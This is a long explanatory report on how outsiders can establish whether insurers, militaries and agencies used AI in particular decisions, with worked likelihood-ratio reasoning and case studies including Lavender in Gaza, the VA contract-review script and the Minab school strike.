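# Verifying how AI is used inside organizations that will not disclose it

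## What outsiders need to establish, and what counts as evidence

Insurers, police forces, armies and government agencies use AI systems in decisions about particular people, and many do not disclose which systems they use or in which cases. Verification here means finding out from outside, with evidence a sceptic would accept, what parts a machine and a person played in a decision. Patients, reporters, judges and legislators all attempt this, as do rival states when the decision is military.

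In a hypothetical case, a health insurer called Calder refuses to pay for a patient's back operation. The denial letter contains a doctor's name and a one-sentence explanation. The patient asks whether the doctor or a program made the decision, and Calder replies that it does not discuss its internal processes.

### Four claims in one question

The patient's question involves four separate claims. *Access* means Calder has a program that can assess such requests, on its own machines or through a contractor. *Use* means the program ran on her request. *Influence* means Calder would have decided differently without the program's output. *Human review* means a person had the time, information and authority to overrule the program.

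An organization's access to AI, or its use of AI somewhere, is weak evidence that it used AI for a particular decision, such as refusing to cover a patient's treatment. In *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, reported that 84% of 93 health insurers use AI somewhere in their business. Of the 76 that sell individual policies, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to help approve requests for treatment in advance. Only nine were using, planning or exploring it for denials, and four of those nine had a tool in production. The insurers supplied these answers themselves around January 2025, so today's numbers may well be higher.

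Proof that a model was used does not establish that it influenced the decision either. One insurer in the survey described a model meant to approve requests automatically or pass them to a person, but never deny them. Suppose Calder runs a similar model. The model did not deny the operation, but it passed the request to the doctor instead of approving it, and the doctor may have read the file with that in mind. A log of the model's run cannot show whether that happened.

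A Canadian court faced a version of this problem in *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), a case described in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026). Immigration officers used Chinook, software that displays an applicant's information and offers ready-made reasons for refusal. The court treated Chinook as an organizational tool and found the officer's reasoning unfettered. Because officials had deleted the Chinook spreadsheets daily, the applicant could not examine how the display might have influenced the officer. Insurers make similar arguments about their own tools. UnitedHealth, for example, has called its prediction tool a guide for physicians.

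Whether a human reviewed a decision is a separate question from whether a program influenced it. Both are true when a doctor with an hour and the full file follows the program's advice for good reasons. A doctor who signs 300 refusals in an eight-hour day has an average of 96 seconds for each, whether or not a program is involved.

Legislators tend to base their rules on this claim. A New Jersey bill would bar insurers from letting AI make the final decision to deny home, auto and flood claims, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation, according to *New Jersey bill targets AI-powered insurance claim denials* (Santiago, 2026). But *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* (Tahir and Sausser, 2026) reports that most of the state legislation the law professor Daniel Schwarcz has seen requires a human sign-off without defining how much review is enough. Schwarcz added that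 people grow lazy over time and approve whatever the computer suggests. The signature on Calder's letter is therefore weak evidence that the person who signed it reviewed the decision carefully.

Forensic scientists have long separated the question of whether the glass on a suspect's jacket came from a particular window from the question of whether the suspect broke the window. *DNA commission of the International society for forensic genetics* (Gill, Hicks and colleagues, 2018) insists on a separate evaluation at each level and warns against automatically carrying a result from a lower level, such as the source of the glass, up to a higher one, such as who broke the window. It allows exceptions where the circumstances leave no gap between the levels. The equivalent here would be a system that issues refusals without anyone checking them first. In that case, proof that the system was used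 is also proof that it influenced the decision, and it rules out human review.

### Why organizations withhold the answer

Calder gave no reason for its silence. Organizations that do give a reason usually cite classification, trade secrecy, a confidentiality agreement or customer privacy. These differ in what they cover and who can lift them.

A state classifies information when it judges that releasing it would damage national security. Classification is the hardest barrier to overcome because it can hide even the existence of a system. It is also the most important barrier in military cases such as the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

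Trade secrecy protects information that is valuable because competitors lack it, such as the code of the program Calder bought. It is a poor reason to hide whether the program ran on a given day. Cofone (2026), in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, makes the same point about error rates, which a company can disclose without disclosing any code. Companies also argue that openness would let people game the system. Cofone answers that gaming requires criteria people can change easily without really improving their standing. A patient cannot do much about the state of her spine, but her surgeon could learn to word requests to suit the program, so the concern has some merit. However, it applies to disclosing the program's criteria, and hardly at all to disclosing that the program was used.

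Calder and its vendor may have signed a confidentiality agreement that bars each from talking about the other. Calder might then be willing to answer but risk breaching the contract by doing so. Companies can also cite customer privacy. Cen and colleagues describe how OpenAI did this when the New York Times sought users' output logs in a copyright suit. But customer privacy protects third parties, so it gives Calder no ground for withholding the patient's own file from her.

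The remaining case is an organization that no law requires to answer and that prefers not to. Regulators sometimes withhold the information too. State law keeps company-level answers to the NAIC survey confidential, so regulators can know which four insurers had a denial tool in production, but those insurers' customers cannot.

The right remedy depends on the reason an organization gives for not disclosing. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) describes phased disclosure, in which an organization releases general information first and finer detail only if the first answers look doubtful. This is suitable when the organization cites trade secrets, as is having an auditor read the code under a non-disclosure agreement. Neither helps when an organization simply doesn't respond, in which case a law or court order is needed to compel disclosure.

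### Who can reach what

| Outsider | Can reach | Usually cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | The decision letter, their own file, the appeal process | Other people's cases, the system and its logs |
| Reporter | Employees, leaked papers, public contracts | Anything that only a legal order would produce |
| Court | Documents and sworn answers from the parties | Deleted records, much classified material |
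| Legislator or inspector | Testimony, industry surveys, site visits where a law or treaty allows them | Systems and sites that nobody declared |
| Vendor | Contracts, bills, usage records on its own servers | What the customer did with the output |
| Rival state | Satellite images, intercepted messages, informants | The reasoning behind a single decision |

The vendor is often best placed to establish use, but it learns little about influence. The patient has the strongest interest in the answer but the least access to evidence. She could sue, and she might obtain Calder's logs in *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit in which a court can order a party to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. But Cen and colleagues found a Catch-22 in the cases they studied, where claimants needed the evidence they were requesting in order to justify the request. Weak outside evidence can therefore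 be useful even when it proves little, because it may be enough to persuade a judge to order the release of stronger evidence.

Cen and colleagues list seven things that AI companies have and their opponents lack: the model, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. The logs and documentation matter most to the patient. She would need the model mainly to test its influence, for instance by running her request through it again.

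Inspectors can avoid the Catch-22 if the law lets them examine a company without first proving a case against it. US insurance regulators planned a 2026 pilot to examine insurers' use of AI, despite heavy criticism from trade groups (Hilton, 2025, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*).

### What a running model leaves behind

A trained AI model consists of *weights*, the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Running a trained model to get an output is called *inference*. Language models read and write text in *tokens*, chunks about as long as a short word. Vendors commonly charge by the token, so a bill shows roughly how much text the model processed.

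*Telemetry* is the record that a system generates about its own use, such as logs, token counts, storage volumes and billing. If Calder sends its requests to a vendor's servers, the vendor may hold telemetry showing a run at 10:42 on the morning of the refusal. If Calder runs the model on an *air-gapped network*, which has no connection to the public internet, the vendor may receive no telemetry after delivering the model. Air gaps are common for classified systems and would be unusual for an insurer.

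A *cryptographic hash* is a short code computed from a file. It does not reveal the file's content, and any change to the file changes the code. Calder could give a regulator the hash of each day's log, keep the log private, and prove years later that nobody had rewritten it. The hash would not prove that the log was complete or accurate on the day Calder made it.

### How much a piece of evidence is worth

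Suppose Calder now denies that any program assessed the request. Whether that should change anyone's mind depends on how often an insurer that had used one would make the same denial. *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence* (Fenton and Neil, 2021) defines the *likelihood ratio* as the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio near 1 does neither.

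All the percentages in the Calder example are invented for illustration. If an insurer that had used a program would deny it 95% of the time, and one that had not would deny it 98% of the time, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.98, or 0.97, so the denial is almost no evidence either way. Now suppose a reporter finds an invoice for a claims-review program. If such an invoice would turn up for 90% of insurers that have the program and 10% of those that do not (because of a cancelled trial or a bill for a different product, for example), the ratio for access is 0.90 / 0.10, or 9.

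A ratio of 9 does not mean that the claim is 90% likely to be true. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), official guidance for England and Wales, warns experts against that mistake, known as the prosecutor's fallacy. The ratio multiplies whatever odds the other evidence already supports:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Someone who started at a 10% chance that Calder has the program (odds of 1 to 9) ends at even odds, or 50%, and someone who started at 50% ends at 90%.

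The same invoice is much weaker evidence of use. If the program ran on the patient's request, Calder has it, and the chance of an invoice is 90%. If the program did not run on her request, Calder may still have it for other requests. If the chance of that is 50%, the chance of an invoice is half of 90% plus half of 10%, or 50%. The ratio for use is therefore 0.90 / 0.50, or 1.8. On the Regulator's verbal scale, ratios from 1 to 3 do not help to decide between two accounts, ratios from 3 to 10 mean the observations are "slightly more probable" under one of them, and only ratios in the hundreds mean they are "much more probable". By that standard, the invoice is modest evidence that Calder has the program but is little help in deciding whether it ran on the patient's request.

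Real denials can be stronger evidence than Calder's, though often not by much. In January 2026 David Cordani, chief executive of the insurer Cigna, told a committee of Congress that AI is "never used for a denial", Tahir and Sausser reported. False testimony to Congress carries legal risk, so fewer executives would give it than would approve a misleading press statement. If 60% of those with something to hide would still deny it, the ratio is about 0.6. The share would have to fall below about a third for the denial to count as evidence on the Regulator's scale.

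Wording also matters. Cordani's sentence was about denials and did not rule out using AI to approve or sort requests. The definition of "AI" also varies. The NAIC survey counted generalized linear models, a standard statistical technique, as machine learning but excluded scorecards that follow fixed rules. Two insurers with similar tools could honestly give opposite answers if they define AI differently.

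Several pieces of evidence can together make a stronger case, since the likelihood ratios of independent pieces multiply. The Regulator cautions against counting the same thing twice, which is a real risk when three news stories rely on one former employee. It also warns about the phrase "consistent with". A two-minute refusal is consistent with either a program or a tired doctor having made it. If the accused party offers no explanation, the examiner has to construct an innocent one and assess how probable the evidence would be under both that explanation and the accusation.

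Nobody has data on how often organizations lie about how they use AI, so likelihood ratios in this field are based on judgment. They still help rank evidence and show when an argument rests on a press office's denial.

### Why a negative is harder to prove

One authentic log entry can prove that a program ran on the patient's request. Proving that none did would require Calder to account for every place where one could have run, including its contractors' systems and its doctors' own laptops. In laboratory reports, the Forensic Science Regulator treats "I found none of the material" as a fact, but "None of the material was present" as not necessarily one.

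An empty search is evidence that no program ran, and it is stronger evidence when the search was more likely to find a trace. Suppose a search of Calder's servers would find a trace in 60% of the cases where a program had run. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.40 / 1.00, or 0.4, which lowers a 50% probability that a program ran to 29%. A search that would have caught 99% of cases has a ratio of 0.01 and lowers the same 50% to about 1%. A search that thorough may be achievable for one request on one day, but it is much harder to achieve for the claim that Calder never uses AI on any request.

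Calder may not know the answer itself, so even a sincere denial can be false. One insurer in the NAIC survey stated that it does not use AI and that some of its vendors do. Another regularly surveys its vendors to find AI that came with an acquisition, that the vendor added later, or that the insurer missed at the time of purchase.

Nuclear inspectors have strong legal powers but still have difficulty ruling out undeclared material. In 2024, 137 states had in force both a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more locations. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it reached that conclusion only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material. In a 2026 statement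 to the agency's board, the EU reported that 75 states had the conclusion covering all material and 63 were still under evaluation.

Inspectors of AI would face the same problem with hidden computers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checks for undeclared computing clusters and for secret rooms in data centres, but concedes that developers can increasingly spread training over many smaller sites. A program that reads insurance requests needs far less hardware than such training.

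An innocent insurer is better off proving what did happen. Suppose Calder had kept a *decision record*, which stores what any system output, what the doctor saw and what the doctor decided, with times. Calder could then show the patient that a named person spent twenty minutes on her scans and wrote reasons that refer to them. That would be strong evidence of human review and some evidence that no program influenced the decision. But it would not rule out that a program ran on her file before the doctor opened it.

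## Whistleblowers, leaks and investigative reporting

When an organization will not open its records, outsiders usually depend on someone who has seen them. Soldiers and employees who talked to reporters are the source of much of what the public knows about AI in the Gaza war and about an AI tool that flagged US government contracts for cancellation. How much their accounts prove depends largely on what they could hand over. Some offered only their own testimony, while others supplied usage figures or the software itself.

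### From a tip to a published finding

Suppose a former reviewer at Calder tells a reporter that a program decides on requests for back operations and the doctors just sign its decisions. The reporter first works out what this person could have seen. A reviewer knows what appeared on her screen and how long she spent on each case, but she probably does not know how the program scored a request or whether other offices worked the same way. Someone in purchasing would know the vendor and the price but not what reviewers saw on their screens. A payslip or work email helps confirm that the source held the job she describes.

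Good sources rarely volunteer, and the Israeli reporter Yuval Abraham said in *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a +972 Magazine podcast interview, that he finds most of his military sources himself. He asks people whether they know anyone who worked on a topic and follows the introductions until he reaches someone who did. The conversations can last up to six hours, and he doesn't publish most of what he hears.

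The reporter then looks for stronger evidence than memory, such as a document, video, group chat or code. Abraham said that a claim based on testimony alone needs at least three sources, and often four or five, whereas one authentic document may be enough. To check whether a leaked file is authentic, a reporter can compare it with genuine files from the same organization, show it to a second employee, or ask the person who wrote it.

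Additional witnesses help only if they are independent. If each account of Calder's program has a likelihood ratio of 4 (another invented figure), three independent accounts have a combined ratio of 64. If two of the three people are repeating what the third told them, the ratio is still 4. Finding sources through introductions makes this worse, because those sources know and talk to each other. The usual remedy is to ask what each person saw first-hand and to look for people from different teams.

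Before publishing, the reporter puts the specific claims to the organization and gives it time to answer. This catches mistakes. Even if the organization denies everything, a detailed denial is useful because it contains specific claims that later evidence can contradict. Calder's statement that it does not discuss internal processes contains no such claims.

The reporter then cuts whatever failed these checks and says how many people support each remaining claim. Readers can weigh those numbers but cannot question the sources or see what the reporter left out.

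### Testimony: the Lavender system

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, relied mainly on testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the Gaza war and had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. They described a program, Lavender, that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program learned the characteristics of known members and looked for them in everyone else. The army chose a threshold, and people who scored above it became potential targets.

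Other systems worked alongside it. One, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person entered their family home. The Gospel, which the same outlets had described in November 2023, marked buildings instead of people. Human Rights Watch (2024) later examined four digital tools the army uses in Gaza and concluded that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

Some of the story's best-known figures are better supported than others. Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. One of the six, a senior officer whom the story calls B., said that this number was a peak and changed with the threshold. Only B. gave the figure of 20 seconds to review each target, and he was describing his own routine. Other sources supported the broader point that, for suspected junior militants chosen by Lavender, the army required no check beyond confirming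 that the target was male.

The third figure, an error rate of about 10%, came from the army's own check, according to the sources. Intelligence staff reviewed a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The error rate probably varied, because B. said that officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, and a lower threshold would normally let in more mistakes. Taking 10% of 37,000 therefore doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many people Lavender wrongly marked. The result of the check also depended on who counted as a Hamas operative. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included civil defence workers.

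The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied the central claims, telling the Guardian that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and describing Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The Guardian's coverage is not independent confirmation of the story, because +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the paper (Fortune, 2024).

Better corroboration came from the army itself. +972 obtained footage and slides of a 2023 university lecture by the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. Speaking well before anyone had accused the army over Lavender, he described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said it had identified Hamas missile squad commanders during the fighting of May 2021. The lecture is hard to reconcile with the army's reply to the Guardian, unless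 the army had since dropped that machine or used "identifies" to mean making a final ruling on a person's status.

The evidence for access is therefore strong. Use in targeting is probable, because six first-hand accounts support it, though an official denial contradicts them. If the officers were right that the army told them to treat Lavender's output much like an order, that output also influenced targeting decisions.

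The army's and B.'s accounts of human review could both be true. The army described what its directives require, an independent examination by an analyst, while B. described what he did. Officers could spend 20 seconds on each name even with such a directive in place.

The sources also differed on how long the practice lasted. According to the story, approval to automatically adopt Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war. An officer identified as E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. In the podcast, Abraham said that the check on the target's sex remained the only supervision for many months. The story is therefore better evidence that the practice existed than of how long it lasted.

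A family whose house the army bombed also could not learn from the testimony whether Lavender had marked someone inside. The strikes that the story identifies by date and place targeted senior commanders. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the army opens its systems.

### Usage data: commercial AI in the Israeli military

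Ten months later, the Associated Press reported on the same army using a different kind of evidence. *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) drew on internal company information about the military's account with Microsoft and on interviews with current and former officials and employees.

The story reported that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI artificial intelligence in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than before the week leading up to the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. It does not give the starting level, so use could have risen from ten requests a day to about 2,000, which a single office could produce, or from 10,000 to about two million.

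The other figures measured computing in general. The data the military stored on Microsoft's servers doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024, and its use of those servers rose by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war. Drone video or backups could account for this growth without any AI.

These records establish that the military had access to commercial AI and used it heavily, but they do not connect it to any strike. The reporters could see that the military had relied on transcription and translation tools and on OpenAI models, but not which models. They also could not tell from a usage total whether the military had translated an intercepted phone call or a supply manual.

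In interviews, one intelligence officer said that he used Microsoft's Azure platform to search huge collections of text, for example to find people giving each other directions, and that the army could cross-check the results with its own targeting systems. An intelligence officer also said he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. If he was right, AI output had changed some decisions about targets, but the evidence for this is one unnamed person's account of unnamed strikes. The military said that an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations.

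The wording of the replies matters. OpenAI said it had no partnership with Israel's military, which can be true even though the military was buying OpenAI's models through Microsoft. The Israeli military declined to answer detailed questions but said its AI tools "make more targets faster" without a loss of accuracy. That comes close to conceding that the tools affect the number of targets, less than a year after the military had played down the role of such tools to the Guardian.

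Microsoft declined to comment. Nearly three months later it published what Fortune described as apparently its first public acknowledgement of its deep involvement in the war. It said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. By then Microsoft was no longer disputing that its technology had been available and used in the war, but it was still unclear what influence that use had had.

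### Leaked code: the Veterans Affairs contracts

In June 2025 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, published a story based on the code of an AI tool that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had used to review its contracts. A source had given its reporters the code and the list of contracts the tool had flagged. Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), had written the first version by his second day in the job. The tool labelled contracts "munchable" if the VA could supposedly do without them.

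Because the reporters had the code, they could check how the tool worked without relying on anyone's description. The tool gave a language model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, and asked for details such as the contract's total value. It then gave the model the same text and asked whether the contract was "munchable". In a companion analysis of the prompts, ProPublica reported that the model had valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands.

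The output also included the model's stated reasons. For one contract, the model filled in every field as "not found" and still judged the contract munchable, on the assumption that it covered administrative support. The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. A language model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its answer, but it shows what a reviewer at the agency would have read.

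The code was clearly authentic. Lavingia discussed specific lines of it with the reporters and admitted mistakes. He had also posted a version of the script on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, in late March. Anyone could have read it there for two months, but only the leak revealed which contracts the tool had flagged.

Access and use are as well established here as they are ever likely to be, but the tool's influence on cancellations is less certain. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them. The VA said that it had 76,000 contracts and had ended nearly 600. If the tool had picked 2,000 contracts at random, about 16 of those 600 would have been on its list. Two dozen is not far above that, but it is a minimum. The VA had not released details of what it cancelled, so the true overlap could be much larger.

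Even a large overlap between flagged and canceled contracts would not prove that the tool influenced the cancellations, because officials might have judged the same contracts dispensable without seeing its output. A better test would compare flagged contracts with similar ones the tool did not flag, but it would require the full list of cancellations. Democrats in Congress had been asking for specifics without success.

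Lavingia and the agency both said that people reviewed every contract before cancelling it. Staff said they sometimes had only hours to justify keeping a contract, and an internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. The email and the staff's accounts concerned cancellations from before Lavingia wrote his tool, so they are a reason to doubt that later reviews were careful, but not direct evidence of how anyone handled his list.

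### When an organization volunteers the answer

Sometimes officials disclose the use of AI on the record, so no leak is needed. One example is Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. In February 2024 she said that machine learning had helped narrow down the targets for more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria on February 2, according to Bloomberg News' *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*. The software came from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses algorithms to find objects in images from satellites and other sources.

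Moore was a named official with direct responsibility, and she was describing recent operations. She may have wanted to advertise the technology, but inventing its role in real strikes would have been risky, so her admission is good evidence of access and use. Her statement that a human checks every step involving AI is weaker evidence, because an official would probably say so whether or not the checks were thorough.

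Two years later, Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, examined whether her statement applied to the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed in Iraq in the February 2 strikes. The US military had acknowledged killing him unintentionally and had sent his family a letter of condolence. A spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 that Moore had described.

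American forces hit more than 85 targets that night, which matches Moore's number, so a literal reading of her statement would include the strike that killed al-Rawi. The second answer also undermines the first, because if the military cannot tell which strikes relied on AI, its failure to find any indication of AI in this one is little evidence that AI was not used. Airwars, which has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments, reported that they did not cover the technology used to choose the target.

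American commanders have since become more open in general terms. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that his forces were using a variety of advanced AI tools in the campaign against Iran, DefenseScoop reported. He added that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. By then the campaign had hit more than 5,500 targets, and such a general statement cannot show what happened at any particular one, including the school in Minab.

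### Who the law protects

Lavingia said that DOGE dismissed him after he gave Fast Company magazine an interview about his work. VA employees who spoke to ProPublica asked for anonymity because they feared dismissal too. As of late 2026, the law protects some insiders who report on AI, but mostly when they report to an official body.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that develop the most advanced AI models. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects any employee of these companies who reports a violation of SB 53. Only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no legal violation. LawAI notes that it is unclear who counts as a covered employee, and that the protections apply only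 to people whose employment contracts fall under California law.

The statute, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107*, sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, requiring a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. According to the text published by FindLaw, a covered employee may report such a concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company, but the statute does not list reporters.

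Developers covered by the internal-reporting rules must also offer an anonymous channel. Tech Policy Press reports that they have to update the whistleblower every month and pass disclosures to officers and directors at least quarterly, leaving out anyone accused in a disclosure. None of this would help Calder's reviewer, because her employer does not develop frontier models and an undisclosed program that reads insurance requests is unlikely to meet the definition of a catastrophic risk.

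Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act applies the EU's general Whistleblower Directive to violations of the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). The directive covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees, though some member states may be late in applying it to AI, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The protection began on August 2, 2026 (eucrim, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*), the same day regulators began enforcing the Act (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

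The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes an online form that people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models can use to report to the EU's AI Office. The office has committed to say within 14 working days whether it can handle the case and to give feedback on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances.

The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, for instance when the authorities have failed to act on a report in time or the public faces imminent danger. However, the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European officer with a story like B.'s could not rely on it.

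The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. According to PolicySoup's bill tracker, the bill is still in committee and would protect employees and independent contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations to their employer, a regulator, the Justice Department or Congress.

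Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, judged the bill strong overall but warned that it could leave out some outside evaluators hired to test frontier models, as well as employees who report violations of state AI law. A broader House proposal, the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also contains a section against retaliation but is only a discussion draft.

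People with security clearances have separate channels. An employee or contractor of a US intelligence agency can complain to an inspector general. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether an "urgent concern" appears credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send the complaint to the intelligence committees of Congress. Members of the armed forces can go to an inspector general or a member of Congress. US law forbids retaliation against people who use these channels properly.

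US whistleblower law does not protect someone who gives classified material to a reporter, which can be a crime under the Espionage Act. A federal employee who tells the press about gross waste or mismanagement can be protected, but only if the information is unclassified and no statute forbids its release. An employee who exposes a script used to cut contracts may therefore have a defence that an analyst who leaks classified targeting work lacks. The analyst can still alert an inspector general, but any findings may stay classified, so the practice could change without the public learning that it existed.

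### How far to trust the method

Few insiders see a whole system. B. knew how long he spent on each target, and another source knew what went into Lavender's training data, but neither could say how every targeting room worked. Staff at the VA told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decision to end a contract. Reporters can combine several partial accounts into a fuller one, but readers then depend on them to do so correctly.

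Sources also have motives. B. said he agreed to talk partly because he believed the army's policy would endanger Israelis in the long run. According to *+972 and Local Call*, an article by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, Abraham sorts his sources into two types. Some believe they took part in crimes and want Israelis to know, while others see nothing wrong with what they did and talk freely. Having both types strengthens the Lavender story. One source defended the limited checking, arguing that a junior militant was not worth an officer's time. He had little reason to invent a practice he approved of, and his account agreed with those of its critics.

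Reporters also have aims. Abraham, for example, said that his investigations focus on exposing war crimes and that he decides what goes into the story. Readers cannot tell whether the unused hours of interviews contained examples of careful review. Publishing how many sources support each claim helps, but it does not show what the reporter left out.

Leaked material also goes out of date. By the time the Lavender story appeared, the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for bombing in their homes, according to the story's sources. The AP's storage figure was seven months old at publication. VA officials would not say whether they would keep using Lavingia's tool. A leak can show what an organization was doing on a certain date, but someone has to check again before treating that as current practice.

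The absence of leaks is weak evidence that an organization has no hidden use of AI. If one in ten hidden uses leaked, silence would have a likelihood ratio of 0.90, which would barely lower the probability of hidden use. The real rate is unknown and must vary a great deal. Abraham noted that military service is mandatory in Israel, so many people there have worked inside the system. A tool run by five engineers at a private company has far fewer potential witnesses.

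Censorship lowers the rate further. GIJN reported that Israel's military censor blocked 613 articles in 2023 and interfered with more than 2,700 others, and that both numbers more than doubled in 2024. Meron Rapoport, an editor at Local Call, said his newsroom does not investigate some subjects because it knows the censor would stop the story.

Despite these weaknesses, insiders and reporters have made most of the first discoveries in this field. Partial exceptions include Moore's voluntary disclosure, an officer's 2023 lecture about a machine like Lavender, and Lavingia's script, which was already public. But it took insiders to reveal how little checking Lavender's targets received and which contracts the script had flagged.

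Published reporting can also prompt institutions with more power to demand answers to act. Microsoft made its acknowledgement after the AP's story, and later reporting by the Guardian and its partners on Unit 8200 led the company to stop providing some services to the unit. Within days of ProPublica's investigation, members of Congress cited it when they questioned the VA's use of AI.

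## The Minab school strike: what outsiders learned about AI's role

On February 28, 2026, the first day of American military operations against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Within two weeks, outsiders had good evidence of who had fired them and a rough account of why the school had been a target. AI's role took much longer to emerge, and the best account of it still comes from reporters' unnamed sources.

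Even the number of dead is unsettled. The New York Times (2026) reported that Iranian officials said at least 175 people had died, most of them children. A UN fact-finding mission later reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died. Four months after the strike there was still no complete list of the dead, according to an Associated Press story carried by 95.5 WSB, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026).

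### Who fired the missile

On March 7 President Trump said, without offering evidence, that Iran was responsible for the strike. According to ProPublica, Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources, said the next day that it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school. Iranian state media later showed fragments from the site, which Bellingcat and others identified as parts of a US-made Tomahawk. The United States is the only party to the war known to have these missiles.

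The fragments are weaker evidence than the video. Tomahawks also hit the naval base next door, and Iran's government controlled the area, so someone could have moved a piece from the base to the school. The video is also limited, because it shows a missile hitting the base and not the school. The New York Times largely made up for this with satellite images, social media posts and other verified videos, which indicated that a precision strike had damaged the school at around the same time as the attacks on the base.

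Satellite images also showed that the building, once part of the base, was fenced off from it at some point between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near it came down, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt and the walls were painted blue and pink. Anyone comparing old and new images would have had reason to ask whether the building was still military.

None of this shows whether AI helped choose the target. A Tomahawk flies to the coordinates it receives, and the crater looks the same whether they came from an analyst, an old database or a program.

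### March: outdated data, and an early verdict on AI

On March 11 the Times reported the preliminary findings of a US military investigation, citing officials and other people familiar with them. According to the findings, officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which still labelled the school as a military target. The Washington Post reported similar information from several people familiar with the strike, in a story that The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). The two papers may have shared some sources, but the account of the bad data is fairly strong because it fits the satellite evidence and the officials were admitting a fault that the president had denied.

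By then many people suspected AI. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how much the military was using it in Iran. The officials who spoke to the Times said investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, and that the cause was more likely ordinary human error.

A week later, Albergotti (2026) went further in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, citing former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign. They said a fixed site like the Minab base would normally be a "deliberate" target, which staff select in advance and keep on a list that Central Command has compiled over decades. People would normally review the target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike and, if anything seemed odd, ask for a computer-vision check, in which software compares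 satellite images pixel by pixel. On this account, AI was a safeguard that staff may not have used. Albergotti added that software might well have caught the mistake, since even an internet search could turn up the school.

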